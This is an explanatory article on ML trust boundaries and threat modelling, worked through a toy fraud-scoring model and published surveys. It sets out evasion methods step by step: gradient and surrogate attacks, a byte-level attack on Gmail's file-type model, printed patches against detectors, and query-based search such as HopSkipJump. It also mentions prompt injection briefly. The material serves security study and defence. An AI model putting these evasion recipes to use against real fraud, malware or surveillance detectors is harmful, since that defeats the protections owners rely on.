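# Trust boundaries on machine learning inputs and outputs, and exposure to evasion, model stealing and training data inference

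## Who supplies the inputs, who sees the outputs, and what each can attack

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings come from data rather than from a programmer. Banks use such models to flag payments that look like fraud, hospitals to read scans, and mail providers to catch spam. Once a model is in use, somebody supplies its input data and somebody receives its predictions. These may be different people, and the model's owner may have no reason to trust either.

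Whether an attacker can attempt evasion, model stealing or training data inference depends largely on whether they can supply inputs, see outputs, or both. Evasion means supplying an input designed to cause a wrong prediction. Model stealing, also known as model extraction, means using a model's outputs to build a copy of it or recover its parameters. Training data inference means using the model to learn facts about the records it was trained on.

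### A model and what it returns

Training data is a set of examples, each of which usually pairs some measurements with the correct answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's answers come close to the correct ones. After that the parameters stay fixed and the owner runs the model on new cases. The measurements for a new case are the input, and the result is the output, or prediction. Many models are classifiers, which sort cases into classes. A classifier can output a score, which is its numerical confidence (for instance, 0.62 that a payment is fraudulent), or only a label, which is the final decision (fraud or not fraud).

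A toy fraud model, the example scorer, makes the difference concrete. Its input is three numbers about a payment. Let x1 stand for the size of the payment compared with the customer's usual spending, x2 for the age of the account, and x3 for the number of payments from that account in the past hour, all rescaled to small numbers. The model is

score = sigmoid(2·x1 − 1·x2 + 0.5·x3 − 1)

and the bank flags a payment as fraud when the score is 0.5 or above. The four numbers 2, −1, 0.5 and −1 are the model's parameters, and there are no others. An unusually large payment pushes the score up, an old account pulls it down, and a burst of recent payments pushes it up a little.

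The sigmoid is a function that squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid gives exactly 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2. A payment with x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 has a weighted sum of 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.62, so the bank flags it. Because the sigmoid always rises with z and passes 0.5 at z = 0, the bank flags a payment exactly when the weighted sum is zero or more.

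The sigmoid also has an inverse, the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 0.6225 is 0.5, the weighted sum from before, so anyone who receives the score can recover that sum, up to rounding. Someone who receives just the label learns only whether the sum was below zero.

### Two boundaries and three attacks

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The input supplier is the person or system whose data the model runs on, whether the data arrives directly or through a relay. An owner who trusts the supplier assumes that it will not craft inputs to mislead the model. The output consumer is anyone who receives a prediction or can observe its effect, and trusting the consumer means assuming that they will not use predictions to reconstruct the model or its training data. More people can observe a prediction's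 effect than owners tend to expect. For example, a shopper whose card is declined learns the label even though the bank sent the shopper nothing. Corrupting the training data is an attack across a different boundary, between the model's owner and the sources of the training records.

A fraudster can evade the example scorer with a small change to the input. The payment above scored 0.62. Making it smaller, so that x1 drops from 1 to 0.7, lowers the weighted sum to −0.1 and the score to about 0.475, and the payment goes through even though the model is working as designed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security), class this as an attack on integrity, meaning one that induces outputs of the adversary's choosing. They class attacks that try to expose the model's structure, parameters or training data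 as attacks on confidentiality.

Model stealing and training data inference are both attacks on confidentiality. Someone stealing the example scorer wants the numbers 2, −1, 0.5 and −1, or failing that, another model that gives the same answers. One way to get such a model is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Training data inference takes several forms. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data, for example whether a particular customer's payment was among the frauds the bank learned from. Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about a person in the data. Model inversion reconstructs what training inputs looked like, and data extraction recovers actual pieces of the training data from the model. The best-known mathematical protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change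 what an observer sees.

An attacker who controls a model's inputs mainly threatens its integrity, because causing a wrong prediction takes a misleading input but doesn't require seeing the result. The main threat to confidentiality comes from people who can see the outputs, since outsiders can learn about the parameters or the training data only through something the model gives out. Papernot and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they sorted published attacks by the access each one needed. Almost all the attacks they list for attackers who control only the input and know nothing of the model's internals are evasion, while the membership inference attack in their black-box group needs both the input and the output.

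Choosing the inputs also helps someone stealing the model, who can pick the ones whose outputs reveal most, and seeing the outputs also helps an evader, who can tell how close an attempt came. A party with both can try an input, observe the result, adjust the input and try again. This ability is usually called query access. A fraudster with query access to the example scorer doesn't need to know in advance that 0.7 is the right value for x1. Sending x1 = 1 returns 0.62 and sending x1 = 0.8 returns 0.52, so the fraudster can see that lowering x1 lowers the score, and one more step is enough. A passive observer sees the outputs and perhaps the inputs, but can't choose which inputs are sent.

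The loop also lets an attacker use one attack to prepare another. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models Deployed in the Government* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker can extract the model first and then plan evasion on the copy. This turns a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only use the model from outside, into something close to a white-box attack, in which the attacker holds the parameters. A model that stands in for the target in this way, called a surrogate model, need not be a faithful copy to be useful, and the attacker can test inputs on it without the owner noticing.

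### Five cases

The supplier of the inputs and the recipient of the outputs can each be trusted or untrusted, which gives four combinations. The combination where neither is trusted splits into two cases, depending on whether they are the same party.

- The supplier is untrusted and the consumer is trusted. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe an agency that replaces patrols around a hazardous area with a camera and a model that detects people. An intruder carrying a particular painting can walk past undetected. The alarms, if there are any, go to the guards. Can someone who never sees the predictions prepare an input that reliably defeats the model, and where would the necessary knowledge come from?

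- The supplier is trusted and the consumer is not. A statistical agency runs a model of housing growth on its own data and publishes the predictions. In a small community, estate agents could combine these with other datasets to pick out specific houses. How much can people learn about a model, or about its training data, from outputs on inputs they did not choose?

- One untrusted party is on both sides. A broker who resells government-backed loans queries the agency's risk model again and again, well beyond any business need, until he knows the threshold below which a loan will not go to a collection agency. How many queries does each attack take, and how much harder does it become when the model returns labels instead of scores?

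- Both sides are untrusted, but they are separate parties. Suppose the bank sells the example scorer's results to online shops. Buyers supply the payments and shops see the scores. Do the two sets of risks simply add up, or can a buyer and a shop rebuild the loop between them, on purpose or because the buyer can watch what the shop does?

- Both sides are trusted. The bank's own analysts run the model on the bank's own ledgers, and the results stay in the department. Is anything left to attack, and what happens if the trust was a mistake, because an account is stolen or a trusted system passes along content that an outsider wrote?

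A description of an attack can easily obscure the difference between these cases. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* gave the example of adding noise to a normal X-ray image so that the model classifies it as abnormal, and stated that the attacker needed no special privileges. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objects that the attacker still has to get the altered X-ray back into the hospital's image store, and that writing to that store is a special privilege. Noise that would fool the model is harmless if only radiographers doing their jobs can supply images. The post proposes drawing the system and marking the attacker's position in it.

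### How threat models record access

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Published threat models differ in how well they separate the ability to supply inputs from the ability to see outputs.

*SoK*, the 2018 version of the survey cited above, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, has the most direct treatment of trust. It names four classes of actor: data owners, who own or look after the data and the environment in which the system runs; system providers, who build it; consumers, who use the service; and outsiders, who may have incidental access or may only be able to influence the inputs. For a face recognition login, the data owner is the organisation's IT department, the provider is the software vendor, the consumers are the employees, and the outsiders include anyone who might walk up to the camera. Each actor is then classed as trusted, untrusted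 or partially trusted, which means trusted to do or refrain from certain things. *SoK* leaves open which assignments are good, since that depends on the deployment. Consumers often supply inputs as well as receive outputs, so applying the scheme to the five cases means considering each actor's trust separately for inputs and outputs. Partial trust allows for this, since a bank may trust a shop to report payments honestly but not to keep scores to itself.

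Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, classify attackers by capability instead of by actor. They list eleven kinds of access, four of which bear directly on the two boundaries. Prediction access lets the attacker see the model's outputs. Sensor data access lets the attacker manipulate what a sensor captures, for instance by changing an object in a camera's view. Score-based query access lets the attacker query the model and get a confidence for every class, while decision-based query access gives only the decision. The list therefore covers output without input, input without output, and two levels of access to both, and it fits the five cases more closely than the other schemes do.

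NIST, the American standards institute, uses a shorter list. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives six attacker capabilities: control over training data, the model, testing data and source code; query access; and a "label limit", which records whether someone poisoning the training data can also set the labels. Testing data control means being able to alter the inputs of a deployed model, which evasion requires. Query access means submitting queries and receiving predictions, as labels or as confidences. Vassilev and colleagues connect it to black-box evasion and to all the privacy attacks that need no inside knowledge. They class model stealing as a privacy attack, where older security taxonomies would class it as an attack on confidentiality. The list has no capability for someone who sees outputs without submitting anything, such as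 the estate agent in the housing model example.

In Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) ask whether a model returns raw confidence scores or other direct output that someone could record and duplicate, and whether it returns only what its purpose requires. They also ask which customers and partners can authenticate to the service, whether the owner can promptly revoke their access, and whether a third party could build its own service on top of the model. They observe that many attacks begin with legitimate access. Requiring a login does not solve this problem, because a password only establishes who is asking, and the broker in the loan example would have had a valid one.

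*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the scheme with the most recent setting, covers language models sold as cloud services. It draws five trust boundaries: between the client and the interface, between customers who share the same servers, between pieces of text with different authority inside one prompt, between the customer and the provider, and between the provider and its own suppliers. The interface boundary combines two that the field's older literature treats separately, one for the prompts going in and one for the text, probabilities and response times coming out. The paper's six classes of adversary partly separate these two directions. A query-only user sends inputs and sees the outputs. A content injector controls a web page or document that enters the prompt, but is not guaranteed to see the result. A side-channel observer measures timing or watches encrypted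 traffic, and sees no content.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that different areas of research assume different adversaries. Studies of model stealing assume a malicious user and treat the provider as the victim. Studies of prompt injection, where hostile text hidden in a document hijacks a language model, assume a benign user and a malicious third party. Work on cryptographic protection assumes an overly curious provider. Each assumption is reasonable for its own problem, but an owner who reads only one of these literatures will come away trusting somebody by default.

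### How often outsiders have each kind of access

Attack papers usually assume the attacker has certain access, and for a long time nobody knew how often real systems allow it. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Their anonymous questionnaire, which ran from April to July 2023, covered, among other things, whether third parties could access the training data, submit inputs to the model, see its outputs, or obtain the model itself.

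The most common answer, given by 32.8% of respondents, was that third parties could submit inputs and see outputs but had no access to the model or the training data. Another 25.1% said third parties had no access to any of these, and 7.4% said they could only submit inputs. These are percentages of all 271 respondents, 68 of whom left at least one of the four questions blank. Among the 203 who answered all four, about 44% gave the first answer and about a third gave the second.

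Grosse and colleagues then matched the answers to the conditions of each attack.

| Attack or setting | What third parties need | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Outputs without queries | Sight of outputs only | about 10% |

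The three figures in the thirties describe largely the same systems, since the 32.8% that open both their inputs and outputs meet the conditions for all three attacks. A system exposed to one of these attacks is therefore usually exposed to the others. Roughly one in twenty-five systems meets the conditions for white-box evasion, the strongest form of evasion and one that researchers often study. Grosse and colleagues found very little research on model stealing, and none on membership inference, for the setting where an attacker can see outputs but cannot submit queries.

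The 7.4% figure for input-only access may be unreliable. The listed combinations in which third parties could submit inputs add up to 46.4%, but the same survey reports that only 39.5% of respondents allowed such queries at all. Also, if about 10% of systems show outputs without accepting queries, that combination should be listed among the common ones, but it isn't. A labelling error would explain both discrepancies if the 7.4% were actually for output-only access. This is a guess, but it is a good reason not to rely much on the reported frequency of input-only access.

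The answers on how many queries a third party may submit were lopsided. The table compares them with the number of queries that published attacks need. Grosse and colleagues took the attack figures from two earlier surveys, one of 11 papers on black-box evasion and the other of 40 papers on model stealing.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Stealing papers that need this many |
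|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

Of the respondents who allow any queries, about seven in ten allow either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on query limits that hardly occur in practice. This seems somewhat too harsh. An attack that needs 1,000 queries works just as well on a system with no limit, and adding up the rows shows that about 24% of respondents allow at least that many. The lopsided answers do suggest that few owners have picked a limit with an attack in mind. In the same data, neither knowledge of security nor knowledge of AI security had a statistically significant relation to how much access a system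 gave. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the business model or the application determines access.

The percentages are rough. The respondents came through social media, online communities and personal contacts, most of their employers had headquarters in Europe or North America, and the reported margin of error is around 6%. The answers are self-reported, so they cover only the channels that practitioners know about. The questionnaire did not distinguish scores from labels, because pretests showed that the question was too specific for such a mixed group. Meeting an attack's conditions means only that somebody could attempt the attack, not that it would succeed.

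The definition of "third party" is a larger problem for assessing trust. Grosse and colleagues distinguished access within a company, which included employees and clients, from access by a third party, meaning anyone. A paying subscriber to a prediction service may therefore have counted as an insider. But a provider can't vouch for its subscribers, so if respondents followed the definition, the share of systems exposed to untrusted queries is higher than the table shows.

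No later survey of comparable size appears to have asked about access, so the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues is still the best available measurement. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, about their background, their experience and how much attacks on machine learning worried them. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 research papers on language model services, not deployed systems. The 2023 survey probably understates how often customers can now supply inputs and see outputs. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues describe cloud services as the main way organisations now use large language models, and such services take inputs from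 customers and return outputs to them.

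## Evasion by suppliers who cannot see the result

The intruder in the hazardous-area example never sees what the detector reports, but this doesn't protect the agency, because a missed detection lets the intruder through whether or not the intruder learns of it. The hard part is knowing beforehand which change will evade the detector. An attacker can learn this from the model's parameters, from a different model trained for the same task, or from general experience of what detectors miss.

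### Finding the smallest change

Researchers usually write evasion as an optimisation problem. If f is the model, x the original input and δ (delta) the change made to it, the attacker looks for

the smallest δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ is permitted

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) give this definition in *Transferability in Machine Learning* without the last condition, which covers what the attacker can't change or must keep intact.

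Someone who holds the parameters of the example scorer can solve the problem by hand. Take a payment with x = (1.5, 0.5, 1). Its weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2 and its score is 0.88, so the bank flags it. To get it through, the fraudster has to bring the sum down by 2. Raising x1 by one unit adds 2 to the sum, raising x2 by one unit subtracts 1, and raising x3 by one unit adds 0.5. This list of rates, (2, −1, 0.5), is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the sum rises fastest, so the shortest way down is to move in exactly the opposite direction:

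δ = −(2 / 5.25) · (2, −1, 0.5) ≈ (−0.76, 0.38, −0.19)

The 5.25 is 2² + 1² + 0.5², and the length of the change is 2/√5.25, or about 0.87. The new payment, roughly (0.74, 0.88, 0.81), is on the threshold, and any further step in the same direction crosses it.

The smallest change that works depends on how the attacker measures size. If size means the largest change to any single number, the best plan is to move all three numbers by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the sum. Moving each by one unit lowers the sum by 3.5, so 0.57 is enough. If size means how many numbers change, changing one is enough, since lowering x1 from 1.5 to 0.5 also reaches the threshold.

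In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker can't solve the problem in one line of algebra. Vassilev and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method and many successors. The fast gradient sign method changes every number in the input once, up or down, by the same amount. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers showed in 2004 that linear spam filters could be evaded, and two groups independently arrived at the gradient method in 2013.

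### When only part of the input can change

A fraudster can rarely set all three numbers. One who insists on stealing a fixed amount cannot change x1, and one who can only buy an older account controls just x2. For the example scorer, the shortest successful change is the weighted sum divided by the length of the vector of weights on the inputs the attacker controls.

| Numbers the fraudster can change | Length of their weights | Shortest change that reaches the threshold |
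|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| x1 and x2 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| x1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 4 |

The fraudster with the older account must raise x2 by 2, from 0.5 to 2.5, which is more than twice the distance in the unrestricted case. Preventing the fraudster from changing x1 increases the distance greatly, whereas preventing changes to x3 has little effect. An owner who can't trust the suppliers can therefore reduce exposure by relying on measurements that suppliers find hard to influence.

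The altered input must also still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware must still run, and a fraudulent payment must be large enough to be worth stealing, even though a smaller one would pass. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks designed for images often produce impossible inputs when researchers apply them to network traffic or program files, because the features depend on one another. A list of altered features may therefore not correspond to any real file.

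The protection this gives depends on how much freedom the format leaves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to help send each attachment to the right malware scanner, so a malicious PDF that Magika misidentified could go to a scanner built for other files. Google had published the model with its parameters, and Gmail ran the same version, so anyone who could send an email could mount a white-box attack.

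Their method adapts the gradient to bytes, which can only take whole values. The attacker uses the gradient to find the positions that most affect the classification, tries replacement values there, keeps the best one, and repeats. When Nasr and colleagues did not require files to still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of their test files. They then restricted the attack to "blind spots", which are bytes that a program ignores or that hold only comments, names and similar text. Across seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, changing 13 bytes gave 90% success, and changing more gave 100%. The restricted attack needed only a handful more bytes, partly because most formats tolerate a lot of irrelevant content.

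Nasr and colleagues also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with permission from the Gmail team. They had to remove the file extension, because Gmail also routed files by extension, and they picked a sample that popular antivirus scanners missed. The test shows that the weakness affected the whole pipeline, but changing 13 bytes was not enough by itself. The test also wasn't entirely blind, because they could see what arrived in their own account.

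### Preparing the attack on a surrogate

Most owners don't publish their models' parameters. An attacker without them can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, solve the optimisation problem on the surrogate and send the resulting input to the real model. This works when the attack transfers, meaning an input made to fool one model also fools another.

Suppose the fraudster controls only x2 and trains a surrogate of the example scorer with weights (1.8, −0.8, 0.6) and constant term −1.1. The payment's weighted sum on the surrogate is 1.8, which the fraudster can bring to zero by raising x2 by 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, to 2.75. On the real scorer, the sum becomes 3 − 2.75 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.25 and the score 0.44, so the payment goes through.

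Suppose instead that the surrogate's weights were (1.8, −1.2, 0.6), with the same bias. This surrogate overestimates how much weight the bank gives account age. It gives a sum of 1.6 and suggests raising x2 by only 1.33, to 1.83. The real sum is then 0.67 and the score 0.66, so the bank flags the payment. Both surrogates resemble the real model and get the direction right, but the fraudster cannot tell whether they have the one that works or the one that fails, which has a single weight off by 0.2 in a way that makes the suggested change too small.

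The fraudster can rely less on luck in two ways. One is to overshoot. With the surrogate that failed, continuing past its threshold until its score drops below 0.31 gives an x2 above 2.5, which works on the real scorer. The other is to train several surrogates and look for an input that evades all of them. With these two surrogates, this gives an x2 of 2.75. Both methods require larger changes, which may cost more or look odd.

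Early experiments showed that attacks can transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the same small change could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Papernot and colleagues then measured the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They split the training images into five separate groups of 10,000, trained a model on each, and tested attacks made for one model on the other four. For logistic regression, the example scorer's model family, more than 94% of the attacks transferred. For neural networks, at least 49% did. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates the likely reason with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different MNIST images and so have similar weak points.

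Transfer between different kinds of model varied much more. In the same experiments, decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the inputs made for other kinds of model, and neural networks between 1% and 38%. The setting was easy for the attacker because the surrogate and target learned from the same collection of images, and in the tests within one kind of model the gradient attack could shift each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

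Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify two factors that affect whether an attack transfers, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Universal perturbations also suit an attacker who cannot see the result. Vassilev and colleagues describe these as single changes that cause errors when added to most images and that carry over between network designs. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that attacks aiming for any wrong answer transfer easily, while attacks aiming for one particular wrong answer rarely do. This difficulty doesn't protect two-class models such as fraud, spam or malware detectors, because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

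The Gmail study gives the best recent measurement, because it tested a production model and varied what the attacker knew. Nasr and colleagues trained surrogates on files from a similar distribution, using the same design as Magika but different random starting points. Attacks made on one surrogate and limited to ten changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the parameters. Training more surrogates closed much of the gap. When the defender also hid which parts of each file the model reads, attacks made on a single surrogate succeeded much less often, but a large ensemble (they trained up to 4,096 models) still raised the success rate above 90%.

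A blind attacker with one surrogate therefore has a fair chance of success on each attempt. That's enough for someone who sends thousands of emails, but much less attractive to someone who has to walk past a guarded camera. An attacker who can see the target's outputs can train the surrogate on them, which makes evasion more reliable.

### Cameras and other sensors

When a model reads from a camera, the model's owner often trusts the camera and may own it too. But anyone who can walk into view can supply part of the input, so the trust boundary lies between the scene and the camera.

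Sehatbakhsh and colleagues take the painting in the hazardous-area example from *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys and colleagues, 2019), which used a printed patch to hide the person holding it from a person detector. This is an extreme case of partial control in the optimisation problem. The attacker can change only the patch, not the rest of the image, but can change it as much as they like because it doesn't need to be invisible. A guard watching the screen would notice someone carrying a strange picture, but the agency relies on the detector instead.

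In a physical attack, unlike a digital one, the attacker prints one pattern that the camera may see from any distance or angle and in any light, so a pattern tuned to one photograph may fail in the next. Vassilev and colleagues describe expectation over transformation, which addresses this by optimising the pattern across many simulated views. They also list physical attacks that worked in tests, including printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system miss their wearer or take them for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Hiding from an object detector is harder than fooling a classifier, because a detector examines many overlapping regions of the image at different scales and the attacker has to defeat it in all of them.

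In these tests the researchers generally knew a lot about the model they were attacking. An intruder facing an unknown detector has to make the attack transfer to it and still work when printed, so laboratory success rates probably overstate the danger from such intruders. The rates understate the danger where the owner uses a detector that anyone can download.

### How real attackers go about it

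The best-known objection to this research is that criminals don't work this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no incidents caused by gradient attacks. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had marked about 9,000 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In the rest, attackers had used old tricks. Vassilev and colleagues, who give a smaller total of 4,600 pages, mention cropping, masking and blurring images.

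Other evidence supports this objection. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which American states were using for unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues list the methods as masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. In a later fraud case, a man used wigs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the objection to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders have no access to those models' gradients and usually can't query them, so the practical threat is a simple change made blind, without gradients or queries.

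The phishing evidence has a gap, though, because the company's analysts looked at pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A good gradient attack would get the page classified as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would see it. Incident databases can miss attacks too, since a successful evasion may look like an ordinary error or go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their slides that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

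Their economic argument is stronger. Attackers choose the easiest method that works, which for most systems is guesswork. Real systems also combine several models with ordinary rules, so beating one model may achieve little. Nasr and colleagues accept this reasoning but argue that Gmail was an exception. A standard algorithm can mislead a published file-type model, whereas writing malware that hides its behaviour from a specialised scanner takes a lot of skilled work.

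Untrusted suppliers are still a risk, because blurring a logo is evasion too. But the objection changes the order in which an owner should fix things, since a defence tuned to tiny mathematical changes may do nothing about a cropped image or a wig.

### Protecting a model whose suppliers stay untrusted

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, describes the underlying problem as expecting correct predictions on inputs that nobody has vouched for. The most established remedy, adversarial training, tries to make the model correct on manipulated inputs as well. During training the owner attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, and carries on. Formally, the training algorithm looks for parameters that minimise

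the average over the training examples of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

The example scorer shows why this usually reduces accuracy. An attacker who can make any change of length up to 0.5 can lower the weighted sum by 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Without changing the weights, the bank could still catch every payment it flags today by lowering its threshold to a sum of −1.15, a score of 0.24. It would then also flag every honest payment that scores between 0.24 and 0.5. Adversarial training can find a better compromise because it adjusts the weights too, but Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

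Nasr and colleagues measured how adversarial training affected Magika's accuracy on ordinary files. Without it, the model classified 99% of them correctly. Training it to withstand ten changed bytes reduced this to 97%, and training for fifteen reduced it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. Since malware authors can change more than ten bytes, the researchers dropped the approach. Adversarial training does make surrogates less useful, however. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that attacks transfer less well between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones.

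The defence Gmail adopted scrambles each file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the model reads them. The model learns to classify scrambled files, and the attacker doesn't know the key. Nasr and colleagues tested it against an attacker who had trained 512 surrogate models with other keys, and who still had to change 50 bytes to succeed only 20% of the time. One round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduced it sharply. Papernot had warned that keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because insiders leak and devices can be taken apart. The Gmail design partly addresses this by making the method public and keeping the secret in a key. It still fails against someone who obtains the key, and changing a large number of bytes at random can still fool the model.

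Some methods prove robustness rather than measure it. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which guarantees that no change below a certain length can alter the result. Vassilev and colleagues note that the guarantee usually covers only some inputs. Formal verification proves similar properties directly from the model's parameters, but it doesn't scale well to large networks. Neither method helps against an attacker who can make a larger change than the guarantee covers, such as the person with the printed patch.

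Input checks try to catch an attack before it reaches the model. *Threats through use*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends rejecting or logging inputs that differ markedly from the training data, but warns that attackers can craft inputs to pass such checks. Many of the guide's other measures, such as limiting how often each user may query the model or watching for a series of slightly different inputs, assume an attacker who experiments. A blind attacker who prepares everything on a surrogate model sends only one input, so there are no repeated queries to limit or detect. The remaining defense is to check individual inputs, which has a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that defeated ten detection methods, and later work showing that detecting manipulated inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

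Papernot suggests withholding predictions when the model's confidence is low, as the phishing company did by sending uncertain pages to analysts. If the bank has a person review every payment that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, the fraudster who set x2 to 2.75 and scored 0.44 will have the payment reviewed, and needs an x2 of about 3.35 to avoid that. An attacker who knew the lower limit of the review range could aim just below it, but one who never sees a result has to guess the limit.

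## Evasion by suppliers who can see the result

A fraudster who sees the result of each payment can work out how much to change the next one to avoid detection. Suppose the bank returns a score for each payment, and the fraudster starts with the payment from the previous section, x = (1.5, 0.5, 1), and can change only x2, the age of the account, by buying accounts of different ages. The score is 0.88 at x2 = 0.5 and 0.73 at x2 = 1.5. The logits of these scores are about 2 and 1, so each unit of account age lowers the weighted sum by about 1, and the sum reaches the threshold of zero at about x2 = 2.5. The fraudster needs only two queries to find this threshold and can then use an account of the right age for the real fraud.

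If the bank returns only labels, each query shows only whether the account is old enough. The quickest method is bisection: try the middle of the range, keep the half that contains the threshold, and repeat. Suppose the fraudster knows that the threshold lies between 0.5 and 4.5. After nine queries the remaining range is 4/2⁹ wide, or about 0.008, so finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes nine queries instead of two. This precision matters to the fraudster if older accounts cost more.

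Rounding the scores makes little difference. With two decimals, the fraudster's estimate of the threshold is 2.497. With one decimal, the scores become 0.9 and 0.7 and the estimate falls to 2.13, which the bank would still flag. But that attempt returns a score of 0.6, and a straight line through the last two results gives a new estimate of 2.70, which gets through. With scores rounded to one decimal, the fraudster needs one extra query and ends up using a slightly older account than necessary.

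### Searching with scores

The example scorer has three inputs and a weighted sum that changes at a constant rate. Attacks on larger models use the same idea but have to repeat it. A score-based attack estimates the gradient from differences between scores. On the example scorer, the fraudster could raise one input at a time by 0.1, which would change the logit from 2 to 2.2, 1.9 and 2.05 respectively. Dividing the changes by 0.1 gives the gradient (2, −1, 0.5). This takes four queries, including one for the original payment, and no access to the parameters.

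An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so changing each one separately would take over 150,000 queries for a single step. Attackers change all the numbers at once instead:

1. Generate a random pattern of small changes to the whole image.
2. Query the image with the pattern added and again with it subtracted, and note the difference between the two scores.
3. Multiply the pattern by that difference, so that patterns with a large effect count for more.
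4. Do this for many patterns, average the results, move the image a little in the direction that lowers the score, and start again.

The average is only a rough estimate of the gradient, but it takes far fewer queries.

Random search doesn't need a gradient. The Square Attack, for example, recolours a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls, and undoes it if not. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Pearce and Severi (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of slides for security testers, list it as an attack that requires scores. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell that a change lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.97 is progress, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the threshold. Pearce and Severi rank a label alone as good for the attacker, a label with its confidence as better,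 and a confidence for every class as best.

### Searching with labels

Labels do reveal progress right beside the threshold, where a tiny change can flip them. Decision-based attacks, which need only labels, therefore begin with an input that already passes, however different it looks, and move along the boundary between the two labels towards the input the attacker really wants to send. HopSkipJump, one of the best known, works like this against an image filter:

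1. Take the image that the filter blocks and a harmless one that it accepts. Blend the two, and use bisection to find the mixture at which the filter's answer changes.
2. Add many small random patterns to that mixture and ask for a label each time. Average the patterns, with a plus sign for those the filter accepts and a minus sign for those it blocks. The average points into the region that the filter accepts.
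3. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the filter accepts the result.
4. Use bisection to move back towards the blocked image as far as the filter allows, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the accepted image looks almost the same as the blocked one.

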